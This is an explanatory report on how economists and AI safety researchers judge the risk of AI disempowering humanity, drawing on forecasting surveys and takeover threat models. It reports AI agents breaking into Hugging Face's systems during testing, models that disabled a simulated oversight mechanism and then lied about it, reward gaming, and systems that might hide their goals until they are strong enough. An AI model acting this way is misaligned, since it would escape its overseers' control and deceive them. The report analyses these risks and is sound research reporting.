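# How economists and AI safety researchers assess the risk that advanced AI disempowers humanity

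## The outcome in dispute and the people who dispute it

Human disempowerment by artificial intelligence (AI) is a possible future in which people permanently lose the power to decide the course of their societies, whether or not they survive. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised this worry in the early decades of computing. Today many AI safety researchers, who work to prevent severe harm from AI, give this outcome a substantial probability. Most economists who write about AI study growth, jobs and inequality, and many of them discount disempowerment or leave it out. The disagreement is partly verbal, because disempowerment has several forms and people often have different ones in mind.

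### What disempowerment covers

Extinction is the extreme form of disempowerment. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI system with a strong goal of staying switched on would be safest if nobody remained who could switch it off.

A sudden takeover by AI may stop short of disempowering humanity. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, argued in lectures in November 2026 that an out-of-control swarm of AI agents could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that Christiano puts the chance of a takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

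In the slow form, which researchers call gradual disempowerment, people lose control to AI without any attack. A welfare ministry might hand its decisions to an AI system because the system is quicker and makes fewer mistakes. Banks might do the same with loans, then courts with bail. Each step would be sensible, but thirty years later nobody in the ministry could take the work back, or even judge whether the system still did it in the public's interest. Medicine offers a hint of the mechanism. One clinical study found that doctors were about 6% worse at spotting tumours unaided after some months of working with AI. But this is one study of one skill, and its result is very far from showing that a government could lose the ability to govern.

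A person can consistently think one of these outcomes likely and another far-fetched. Someone who expects machines to need human miners and electricians for decades may fear a takeover and still doubt extinction. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues reply that such a system could work through people in the meantime, by paying them or influencing their leaders. Someone who trusts engineers to make AI obedient, but doubts that firms and governments will keep people in positions that matter, will fear only the slow form. Someone who trusts voters to notice growing dependence may worry most about a system that hides its intentions until voters can no longer stop it. A probability of "doom" therefore means little unless the person giving it specifies the outcome.

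Safety researchers also use a more technical term, "loss of control", whose meaning varies too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and deals mainly with systems that actively undermine control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts "passively ceding control", which would include the case of the welfare ministry. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) requires only that people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. It comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) looked for a common definition that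 regulators and companies could act on, and found none.

Whether loss of control has already happened depends on how it is defined. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November that "significant loss of control events" were already under way, the *Hindustan Times* reported in *'Significant loss of control'*. His claim is defensible under the UN panel's wording, since OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended. It is much weaker under the Safety Report's wording, because people did stop the agents.

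Disempowerment differs from both definitions. People can lose control of one AI system and still run the world. Even a permanent loss of control need not kill anyone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), for example, describes a range of lasting outcomes, up to the "complete marginalization of humanity".

### The safety researchers' argument

The argument begins with AI companies' attempt to build agents that can plan and act across almost every task people do. If the companies succeed, they are unlikely to stop at the human level. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues point out that even a system that thinks no better than a person could run as many copies of itself as the hardware allows, and the copies could exchange information far faster than people can talk.

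The next step in the argument is that such a system may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals that differ from those its makers or users intended. The Safety Report describes two ways this can happen. First, developers may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, training on human feedback made AI systems better at convincing the people who graded their answers, but no better at answering correctly. Second, the system may learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

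An AI would not need malice or consciousness to disempower humanity. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a sceptical commentary, holds that AI models are "tools, not autonomous beings", but still treats alignment as a major unsolved problem. Its example is an agent that developers trained to collect points in a racing game. The agent scored by going round in circles and never won the race, which shows that a tool can do exactly what it was told and still do something nobody wanted.

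The argument depends most on the claim that power is useful for almost any goal. A switched-off system cannot make paper clips, cure cancer or win races, so a capable system with any of these goals has a reason to avoid being switched off. It has similar reasons to acquire money, computing power and knowledge of the people around it. Safety researchers call these instrumental goals, because they serve whatever final goal the system has. While the system is weaker than its overseers, it may do best to hide a conflicting goal and cooperate. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues expect such cooperation to last only as long as neither side could be sure of winning a fight. Two nuclear powers keep the peace because each can destroy the other, but a system that could disable its opponent at no risk to itself would have no such reason to hold back.

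The last step in the argument is that competition pushes developers to deploy such a system before solving the problem. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues cite an estimate by Russell that human-level AI would be worth on the order of 10 quadrillion dollars today, far more than investors have spent so far. Safeguards take time and money, and a company that waits may lose the market to one that does not. States face the same pressure in military matters. In September 2026, Bengio complained in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that the companies admit to catastrophic risks and then say they are locked in a race.

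These steps show that disempowerment could happen, but they do not give a probability. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call the likelihood very hard to determine and rest their case on the precautionary principle, the rule that one should hold back when the harm could be extreme and its odds are unknown. There is plenty of evidence of mismatched goals, in small systems and large, but the evidence that AI systems pursue power comes from experiments that are often contrived. When researchers gave models a goal and told them to reach it "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. This shows that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur without such an instruction, and it is still far from overthrowing a government.

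The 2026 Safety Report, written with contributions from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries, says that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly". Some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, and where people will use it. They judged that current systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but at levels too low to cause loss of control.

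The Safety Report was published in February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face break-in. In September the UN panel concluded that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it declined to treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the panel and led the 2025 paper, so their conclusions are not independent.

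### How economists model a technology

Economists usually treat a new technology as something that firms buy and use. Hadfield and Koh write in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that the profession has "largely focused on AI as a tool". *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the task-based model as the dominant framework for automation and work. This model divides production into tasks and assigns each one to a worker or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply.

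Staff in an insurer's claims office read forms, check policies, estimate damage and talk to customers. If software takes over the reading and checking, the office needs fewer people for the same number of claims, which economists call the displacement effect. But each claim then costs less to settle, so the insurer may cut its prices, sell more policies and need more people to estimate damage and talk to customers. New tasks, such as auditing the software's decisions, also raise demand for labour (the reinstatement effect). In Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's growth model based on this idea, average wages rise or fall depending on whether displacement or reinstatement happens faster.

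This process takes years because firms have to rework their systems and retrain their staff, and some hardly start. The Safety Report cites one set of US figures in which AI use ranged from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. The economist ends up with a projected path for output and wages, and a split of income between workers and the owners of capital. *GATE* (2025), a growth model built specifically for AI, takes the same approach, with AI gradually taking over a fixed set of labour tasks.

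A machine in such a model has a cost and a level of productivity but no goal. Making the machine more capable does not give it one, as recent work on transformative AI shows. That term usually means AI able to change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main network of American academic economists, held a conference at Stanford in September 2025 for which the organisers asked contributors to assume something stronger, a "country of geniuses in a data center". Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, uses this phrase to mean millions of systems at or above the level of the brightest people in nearly every field of thought, each working 10 to 100 times faster.

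Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* describes Restrepo's analysis of the labour market in an economy with transformative AI, where labour's share of income approaches zero. This is a grim result for anyone who lives on wages, but in the ordinary accounting it means a rising share for the people who own the machines. Assigning the machines' earnings to their owners assumes that the owners control the machines.

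Economists can drop that assumption. Hadfield and Koh compare misalignment to a problem economists know well, the incomplete contract. Just as an employer cannot write a contract that covers every situation, a developer cannot write a reward that does, so nobody can be sure what an AI agent will optimise. They also describe a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes (2023) in which AI can produce either goods for people or copies of itself. Some machines are "mutants" that copy themselves faster than one for one, and the market cannot perfectly separate them from the machines that work as intended. The mutants spread, and in every stable equilibrium the whole economy consists of AI producing AI and human consumption falls to zero.

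Standard economic tools can therefore describe disempowerment, provided the model includes misbehaving machines. The result depends on the assumption that these mutants exist and can pass for ordinary machines, and the model cannot be used to estimate how likely that is. Few economists have modeled disempowerment this way so far. However, in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal list safety risks and decision-making power among nine challenges for the field, alongside growth, innovation and the distribution of income.

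### Who the parties are, and what they can differ on

In this report, a "mainstream economist" is someone who works with the discipline's standard models and statistics and publishes in its usual outlets, whatever their opinion about AI. An AI researcher is anyone who publishes on AI or builds it. An AI safety researcher works on preventing severe harm from AI, including loss of control. Many AI researchers don't work on safety, and some think the worry is premature. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, said in 2024 that general intelligence would take years and maybe decades.

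The groups overlap. Bengio and Christiano are both AI researchers and safety researchers. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and now runs LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build trustworthy AI, according to *The Korea Times* in *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Among economists, Acemoglu was a senior adviser to the 2026 Safety Report, and David Autor and Anton Korinek reviewed drafts informally. According to the report's disclaimer, being named in it does not mean they endorse its contents, but their involvement makes it hard to argue that leading economists have never encountered the safety researchers' arguments.

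Members of any of these groups can disagree about how capable AI will become, what capable AI would do to the economy, and whether people will stay in control of it. These disputes are easy to confuse. For instance, economists who disagree about future wages often do so because they disagree about how capable AI will become. The Safety Report traces many of their disagreements to whether AI will eventually do nearly all valuable work more cheaply than people can.

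Others accept that AI could become this capable but doubt the economic effect. In his paper for the NBER conference, Ben Jones argues that even with unlimited machine intelligence, progress would be slowed by physical experiments, regulation and the time people take to adopt the results. This is a much stronger reason to expect slower growth than to expect safety, because a system could break into computers or deceive its overseers without a boom in national output. Slow adoption would help somewhat, because a system that isn't connected to banks or power grids has fewer opportunities to do harm. Output could also soar while people remained firmly in charge, so a forecast of one extra percentage point of growth, or ten, is not a forecast about human control.

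## The 2026 survey of economists and AI experts on growth and work

Growth forecasts indicate what sort of world economists picture when they think about advanced AI. The most detailed forecasts come from a US survey. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI professionals, skilled forecasters and members of the public to predict growth, work and the concentration of wealth. Respondents then repeated their forecasts on the assumption that AI would surpass people at most tasks by 2030. The second set is more informative because an economist who predicts ordinary growth in the first set may simply doubt that AI will become very capable. That doubt cannot explain a prediction of ordinary growth in the second set, which assumes very capable AI.

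### Who answered

The final sample contained 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 who work on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, paid for the research.

Karger and colleagues found the economists through publications on AI, growth and technology, conferences on the economics of AI, and the staff lists of the 100 top-ranked economics institutions. They drew the industry group at random from research and engineering staff at developers of leading models and at heavily funded start-ups, and the policy group from American think tanks. They recruited the superforecasters, whose accuracy had been measured in earlier tournaments, through existing contacts, and the public through an online survey panel.

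The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 finished it, or about 3%, and Karger and colleagues then removed those who did not meet their criteria. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, calls the 69 economists "leading" in its summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. This overstates their prominence, since only two came from the list of well-known economists, which included every Nobel laureate in the subject. The participants were also younger and more often European than the people invited. Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers for experience and continent, which had little effect on the results, but such weighting cannot correct for the unusual interest in AI that leads someone to spend eight hours on the survey.

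The survey has no separate group of AI safety researchers. Karger and colleagues mostly combine the industry and policy staff as "AI experts". Some of these people may work on safety, but a gap between economists and AI experts in this survey does not measure how economists differ from safety researchers.

### Three versions of 2030

Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable doctoral student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person up to five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.

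In the rapid scenario, AI researchers compress years of work into months or days. No freelance programmer, paralegal or call-centre worker can outperform AI, and robots can work in any home or factory. AI agents can manage a publishing company as well as a highly competent chief executive. An ability counted only if AI could exercise it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios described only AI's abilities, so respondents could assume that regulation, habit or technical difficulties would delay adoption.

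The table gives the average probability each group assigned to each scenario, followed by the groups' median forecasts. A respondent's "overall" forecast takes all three scenarios into account. The economists' 80% interval runs from their median pessimistic forecast, with a 10% chance of a lower outcome, to their median optimistic forecast, with a 10% chance of a higher one.

| | Economists | Economists' 80% interval | AI experts (27 industry, 25 policy) | Superforecasters | Public |
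|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of slow progress | 38.6% | – | 38.1% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Probability of moderate progress | 47.4% | – | 45.9% | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| Probability of rapid progress | 14.0% | – | 16.1% | 12.6% | 18.1% |
| Yearly GDP growth 2025–29, overall | 2.5% | 1.0–4.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Yearly GDP growth 2025–29, rapid | 3.3% | 1.2–5.5% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Yearly GDP growth 2045–49, overall | 2.5% | 0.4–5.0% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
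| Yearly GDP growth 2045–49, rapid | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Adults in the labour force 2050, overall | 58.3% | 50.0–65.0% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Adults in the labour force 2050, rapid | 55.0% | 45.5–61.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Wealth of the richest 10% in 2050, overall | 75.0% | 69.0–80.2% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| Wealth of the richest 10% in 2050, rapid | 80.0% | 69.9–85.2% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

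On average, the economists give a 61% probability to moderate or rapid AI progress, and the AI experts give almost the same. But the economists' overall forecast for US growth is 2.5%, barely above the 2.4% average of the previous five years.

Even in the rapid scenario, the forecasts for growth, wealth concentration and labour force participation have precedents in American history. At 3.5% annual growth, output doubles in 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. Karger and colleagues calculate that the American economy of 2050 would be about a quarter larger than in the overall forecast. But growth averaged about 4% from 1951 to 1973. The richest tenth last held 80% of the country's wealth in 1939, and fewer than 60% of adults were in the labour force in the 1960s, when far fewer women had jobs.

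The fall in work is nevertheless large. Economists expect 55.0% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 if progress is rapid, and 59.2% if it is slow. Among about 270 million adults, that difference is 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million because the calculation is rough. The economists' interval also extends down to 45.5%, which would mean tens of millions leaving the workforce.

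Every group's median forecast is far below the 30% annual growth in some models of explosive growth. The AI experts expect faster growth than the economists do, but their forecasts vary more within their own group than between the two groups. For the late 2040s under rapid AI progress, the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts ranged from 3.1% to 10% annual growth, while the two groups' medians were less than two percentage points apart.

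### Why so much AI would bring so little growth

The economists also gave written reasons, which Karger and colleagues sorted with a language model and checked by hand. The most common reason for expecting modest growth was slow and uneven diffusion. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably, because firms had to reorganise before they gained much from them. One economist recalled that the median manufacturing company took fifty years to switch to electricity, and expected AI to spread faster but not to transform the economy in five years.

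The economists' other forecasts are consistent with this. Under rapid progress, they expected generative AI to assist with 24% of American working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. People would therefore still work more than a third of their hours without such help two decades after AI had surpassed human abilities.

Other economists pointed to physical bottlenecks, since power plants, chip factories and data centres take years to build however capable the software is. Many expected an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change to offset part of the gains. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. A few raised measurement problems. Many uses of chatbots are free and so add nothing to GDP, and recorded medical output may even fall if AI makes diagnosis cheaper.

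These reasons are strongest for the 2020s. The first forecast period ends at the start of 2030, so even in the rapid scenario firms would have almost no time to use the new systems. The economists' median forecast rises only from 3.3% to 3.5% by 2045, even though firms would have had more than fourteen years to use the systems by then. Bottlenecks would also be a much weaker explanation when robots able to build power plants cost no more than people.

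The low growth forecasts are partly defensible because the survey covers only two five-year periods, and a boom could come and go in between. One economist expected growth to peak while firms were adopting AI and fall back afterwards, so a low figure for the late 2040s is compatible with very fast growth in the 2030s. The lack of precedent is a much weaker argument. No country at the technological frontier has sustained double-digit growth for long, but those countries also lacked machines that could do nearly all of their work.

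### Do experts disagree about AI or about economics?

Karger and colleagues quote the economist Tom Cunningham's claim from 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thought that forecasts about AI vary widely mainly because people disagree about how fast its abilities will grow. Their views on how quickly firms adopt AI, or how well its services can replace those of people, mattered less. If he is right, a sceptic and an enthusiast who agreed on what AI could do would mostly agree on its economic effects.

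Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, which is the average squared distance from their mean. To illustrate the method, suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla all expect 2% growth unless AI progress is rapid. Ana gives rapid progress a 10% chance and thinks it would bring 6% growth. Ben gives it 20% and expects 3%. Carla gives it 30% and expects 4%. Each is also unsure about growth in either case, with a standard deviation of one percentage point.

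1. The first part of the variance is each person's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario. A standard deviation of 1 is a variance of 1.
2. The next part is their disagreement about the economics. Their forecasts for rapid progress average 4%, if each person counts in proportion to the probability he or she gives to it. The average squared distance from 4%, weighted in the same way, is 1. But rapid progress has an average probability of only 20%, and they agree about the alternative, so this part comes to 0.20.
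3. Growth also depends on which scenario happens, and none of the three is certain about that. The scenarios are two points apart (4% against 2%), which gives a squared gap of 4. Multiplying this by the average of each person's p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of rapid progress, gives 0.61.
4. What remains is their disagreement about how likely rapid progress is. The variance of 10%, 20% and 30% is about 0.0067, and multiplying it by the squared gap of 4 gives 0.03.

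The total is 1.84. Disagreement does not include each person's own uncertainty, so the relevant comparison is between 0.20 for economics and 0.03 for AI. Ana, Ben and Carla disagree mostly about economics, even though Carla thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as Ana does.

Karger and colleagues applied the same method to the real forecasts, with the slow and moderate scenarios merged into one.

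| Source of variance | Toy example | Economists, GDP growth 2025–29 |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 54% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 11% | 16.1% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 33% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 1% | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the economics explains far more of the variance in forecasts than disagreement about AI progress. The gap is even larger for labour force participation in 2050, where the economics accounts for 39.7% of the variance and AI progress for 0.2%. The other groups' forecasts show the same pattern. A sister survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, supports this finding. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main survey, but also forecast 2.5% growth to 2030.

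This result is weaker evidence against Cunningham's view than it seems, because it depends on how much the economists expect rapid AI progress to raise growth. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla expected rapid progress to bring 32%, 29% and 30% growth, and everything else stayed the same. Their disagreement about the economics would still contribute 0.20, but their disagreement about the likelihood of rapid progress would contribute 5.2. The surveyed economists' differences over the pace of AI hardly affect their growth forecasts, because most think even very fast progress would add only about a percentage point of growth. In a debate that includes people who expect explosive growth, the pace of AI could easily be the main source of disagreement. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample and scenarios may miss the most extreme expectations in the AI industry.

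Another problem with the 2050 figures is that the scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030 but not in the following twenty years. One economist expected AI to reach the level of the rapid scenario by 2050 in every case, while another thought its abilities would level off and doubted that language models could ever get that far. They disagree about AI, but the method counts the effect on their 2050 forecasts as disagreement about economics.

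The questionnaire may also have made respondents' probabilities more similar, because it showed them the average answer of an earlier expert panel before they gave their own. Respondents could also interpret the scenarios differently. Karger and colleagues think this had little effect, because most people who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

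The survey is good evidence that economists who agree about AI can still disagree about its effects in the 2020s, but it does not settle whether the same is true for 2050. Even if it did, that would not show whether they agree about human control, because the method can only sort disagreements about things that respondents forecast.

### What the survey did not ask

None of the questions about AI's abilities, the economy or policy covered how likely people are to lose control of AI. In the closest one, respondents estimated the chance that experts in 2030 would agree that leading AI systems generally carry out requests correctly, avoid obvious harms and need little oversight for most tasks. Such agreement would be reassuring about everyday work, but it would not rule out a system that behaves well because it is still too weak to do otherwise. Respondents also judged six policies, none of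 them a safety measure: retraining, better unemployment insurance, a universal basic income, a job guarantee, a tax on AI's electricity use and a large federal programme to speed up AI development.

The survey's instructions allowed for catastrophe. Respondents who believed that human economic activity would cease had to enter growth of −100%, and several other questions specified zero in case of human extinction. But respondents could record their fear of disaster this way only if they thought it likely enough. For growth under rapid progress, they gave a central forecast, a low forecast with a 10% chance of a worse outcome, and a high forecast. Someone who saw a 5% chance of extinction would have had no reason to enter −100% for any of the three.

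The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some economists themselves brought up social collapse, war or existential risk from AI, particularly under rapid progress. One feared that AI's abilities would grow faster than the means of controlling it and that humanity could lose control "either of AI systems themselves or of global stability", which might destroy most of civilisation. This is very close to the safety researchers' worry. The economist expected faster growth than most respondents did, at 4% a year to 2030.

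Another economist put the risk of a catastrophic outcome by 2050 at 10% or more and entered −100% as the low growth forecast for that year, but gave a central growth forecast of 3.5% to 2030. A superforecaster put the chance of human extinction at 40% if developers built artificial general intelligence, and the chance that they would build it by 2050 at more than 50%. The superforecaster's central growth forecast to 2030 was 3.84%. On their own, these central forecasts make both people look mildly optimistic.

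The economists' central forecast of 3.5% growth for the late 2040s therefore does not show that they considered AI safe, because a central forecast need not reflect a disaster that the forecaster thinks is less than 50% likely. The low forecasts are more informative. Under rapid progress, the median economist's low forecast was 1.0% growth, so at least half of the economists apparently gave the end of human economic activity by then less than a one-in-ten chance. The AI experts' median low forecast was higher, at 2.3%, which is no sign that people in AI companies and think tanks were more pessimistic than economists. However, someone could put the risk of extinction at 8%, which most people would find alarming, and still give the median economist's answers.

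In economists' central forecasts for 2050 after rapid AI progress, more than half of adults are in the labour force, workers receive 45% of business output, and the median household earns $100,000 in 2023 dollars, up from about $81,000. Average life satisfaction falls from 6.7 to 6.5 on a ten-point scale. People evidently still own the machines and receive most of the benefits in this scenario.

The economists assumed that humans would stay in control, but some of that assumption was also built into the questionnaire. In its description of rapid progress, human leadership is still valued, mainly for setting the overall vision, while machines do the daily work. The question about wealth divides all of it among households, so respondents who expected AI systems to control property of their own could not record that view.

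The economists have one argument for that assumption, though few made it explicitly. If adoption is as slow as they expect, people will still hold most jobs in 2050 and firms and governments will still need them, which would make gradual disempowerment less likely by then. But this depends on the weakest part of their forecast, the claim that firms would leave so much cheap and superior labour unused for so long. It also matters which jobs AI takes over. The rapid scenario includes AI that can run a company as well as a very good chief executive. If boards gave AI those few jobs and kept the rest of their workforce, employment and growth might hardly change, but people would no longer be making the decisions.

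## Forecasts of catastrophe from economists, AI researchers and safety researchers

The growth survey by Karger and colleagues left out the probability of an AI catastrophe, but the Forecasting Research Institute has since asked economists about it through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel has made forecasts in regular waves since June 2025. It began with 68 economists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 119 from AI policy, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Of the economists, 54 were professors and 30 worked at one of the top 50 economics institutions.

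### A panel that includes economists

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the ninth wave of a panel survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panellists estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of the world's population (over 800 million people today) within a single five-year period. If AI progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, the median estimates for the same years are 1%, 5% and 10%.

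The forecasts for rapid progress imply a danger that lasts for decades. Subtracting one median from another gives a rough estimate of about four percentage points of risk between 2030 and 2050, and another five between 2050 and 2100. An economist who expects people to learn to manage advanced AI within a few years should expect the risk to decline much faster than these forecasts imply.

The 2% figure for slow progress is surprising, because slow progress until 2030 does not mean weak AI for the rest of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes an earlier wave in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning a system that outperforms a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AGI came,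 the median expert expected it in 2050. So the panel apparently thinks that the same technology is much less dangerous if it arrives later.

In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is riskier because governments and the public have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and prompt protective rules. The panel expects smaller disasters. The median expert gives a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The public's median is 35%. The experts also see a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. These forecasts are good news if the main danger is accidents that gradually get larger, but they offer little reassurance about a system that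 cooperates until it is strong enough to stop cooperating.

LEAP's catastrophe question also counts only deaths. A future in which AI systems make every important decision and nobody dies would not qualify, so the answers do not cover gradual disempowerment. The closest question in the same wave was about democracy. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that two more of the ten largest economies will join China and Russia as authoritarian states by 2040. In that scenario, however, people lose power to other people, who may still control the AI systems.

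The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the ninth wave gives one median for all the experts, which reveals very little about the economists. If all 339 experts from the launch answered the question and every economist entered zero, the median could still be 10%, as long as 170 of the other 271 experts gave 10% or more. The median could also be no higher than 10% if every economist answered 50% and enough of the others gave low figures.

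Indirect evidence suggests that the economists' views are similar to those of other professions. After LEAP's first three waves, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the professions' answers to questions about AI's progress and adoption. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. This is fairly good evidence against the stereotype that economists expect much weaker AI than engineers do, although groups of about 70 people are too small to reveal modest differences. The comparisons reveal little about the professions' views on catastrophe, because the questions did not cover it.

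### From conditional forecasts to a single probability

An economist who wants a single estimate of the risk also needs a probability for rapid progress. In the first wave of LEAP, the average expert entered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The Forecasting Research Institute initially reported these figures as the probability of each scenario.

Critics on an online forum pointed out in November 2025 that the institute had asked panellists to predict how the panel would vote, not how likely each scenario was. The question was what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Someone who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, should have entered 25% for the rapid scenario despite giving it no chance. The institute accepted the point and corrected its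 report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario as the best match.

The critics also objected that even the slow scenario assumes considerable advances, and that panellists had no option for anything less. One of the report's authors replied that panellists only had to pick the closest match, which left room for slower progress, and that some thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Both points are fair, but if panellists differ that much about where AI stands today, they may also have imagined quite different worlds when they estimated the risk under the slow scenario.

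The economists in the growth survey gave ordinary probabilities for the three scenarios. Suppose one of them accepted the LEAP panel's risk estimates for 2100, which were 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, and thought the risk under moderate progress lay between the two. Weighted by the economists' average probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress, the overall risk would be at least 0.386 × 2% + 0.474 × 2% + 0.14 × 10%, or about 3%. Using 10% for moderate progress raises it to about 7%. No economist gave these figures, and they mix medians and averages from two samples, so only their rough size matters. But a 3% chance of more than 800 million deaths is an expected loss of at least 24 million lives. Someone who holds these views may reasonably argue about what to do, but can't treat the risk as negligible.

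The true figure could well be higher if the panel is underestimating AI's progress, as its record so far suggests. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best system to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed. This is a reason to give the rapid scenario more weight, but it isn't direct evidence of how dangerous that scenario would be.

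### AI researchers

The best-known estimates come from people who build or study AI, few of whom work on safety. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who published in leading AI conferences and journals. The project's *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest round.

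In 2023 one version of the main question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. Kauk notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) that individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

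AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports the main results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median answer to the same question doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%.

AI researchers became somewhat more worried during 2024, but the doubling of the median exaggerates the change, because people asked for a small probability tend to choose round numbers. If 51 of 101 researchers answer 5% and 50 answer 10%, the median is 5%. If one person then moves from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, although the average hardly changes. Something similar probably happened here. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least 10% in 2023, depending on the wording of the question. In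 the latest round, according to Portfolio, the share across three versions of the question was 51%.

Most AI researchers are also optimistic on balance. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% thought that machines better than people at every task would be more likely to bring good outcomes than bad. Nearly half of these optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 5% or more. Many AI researchers therefore share the optimism of an economist who expects AI to make people much richer, but many of them would not accept that the expected gains rule out catastrophe.

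The answers in the latest round were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, so they predate the break-in at Hugging Face and the other events of 2026. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less in the venues where the survey finds people to invite.

### Why surveys of the same profession look so different

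A survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (2025) suggests much less alarm. Only 3% named existential risk when describing their main concern about AI in their own words.

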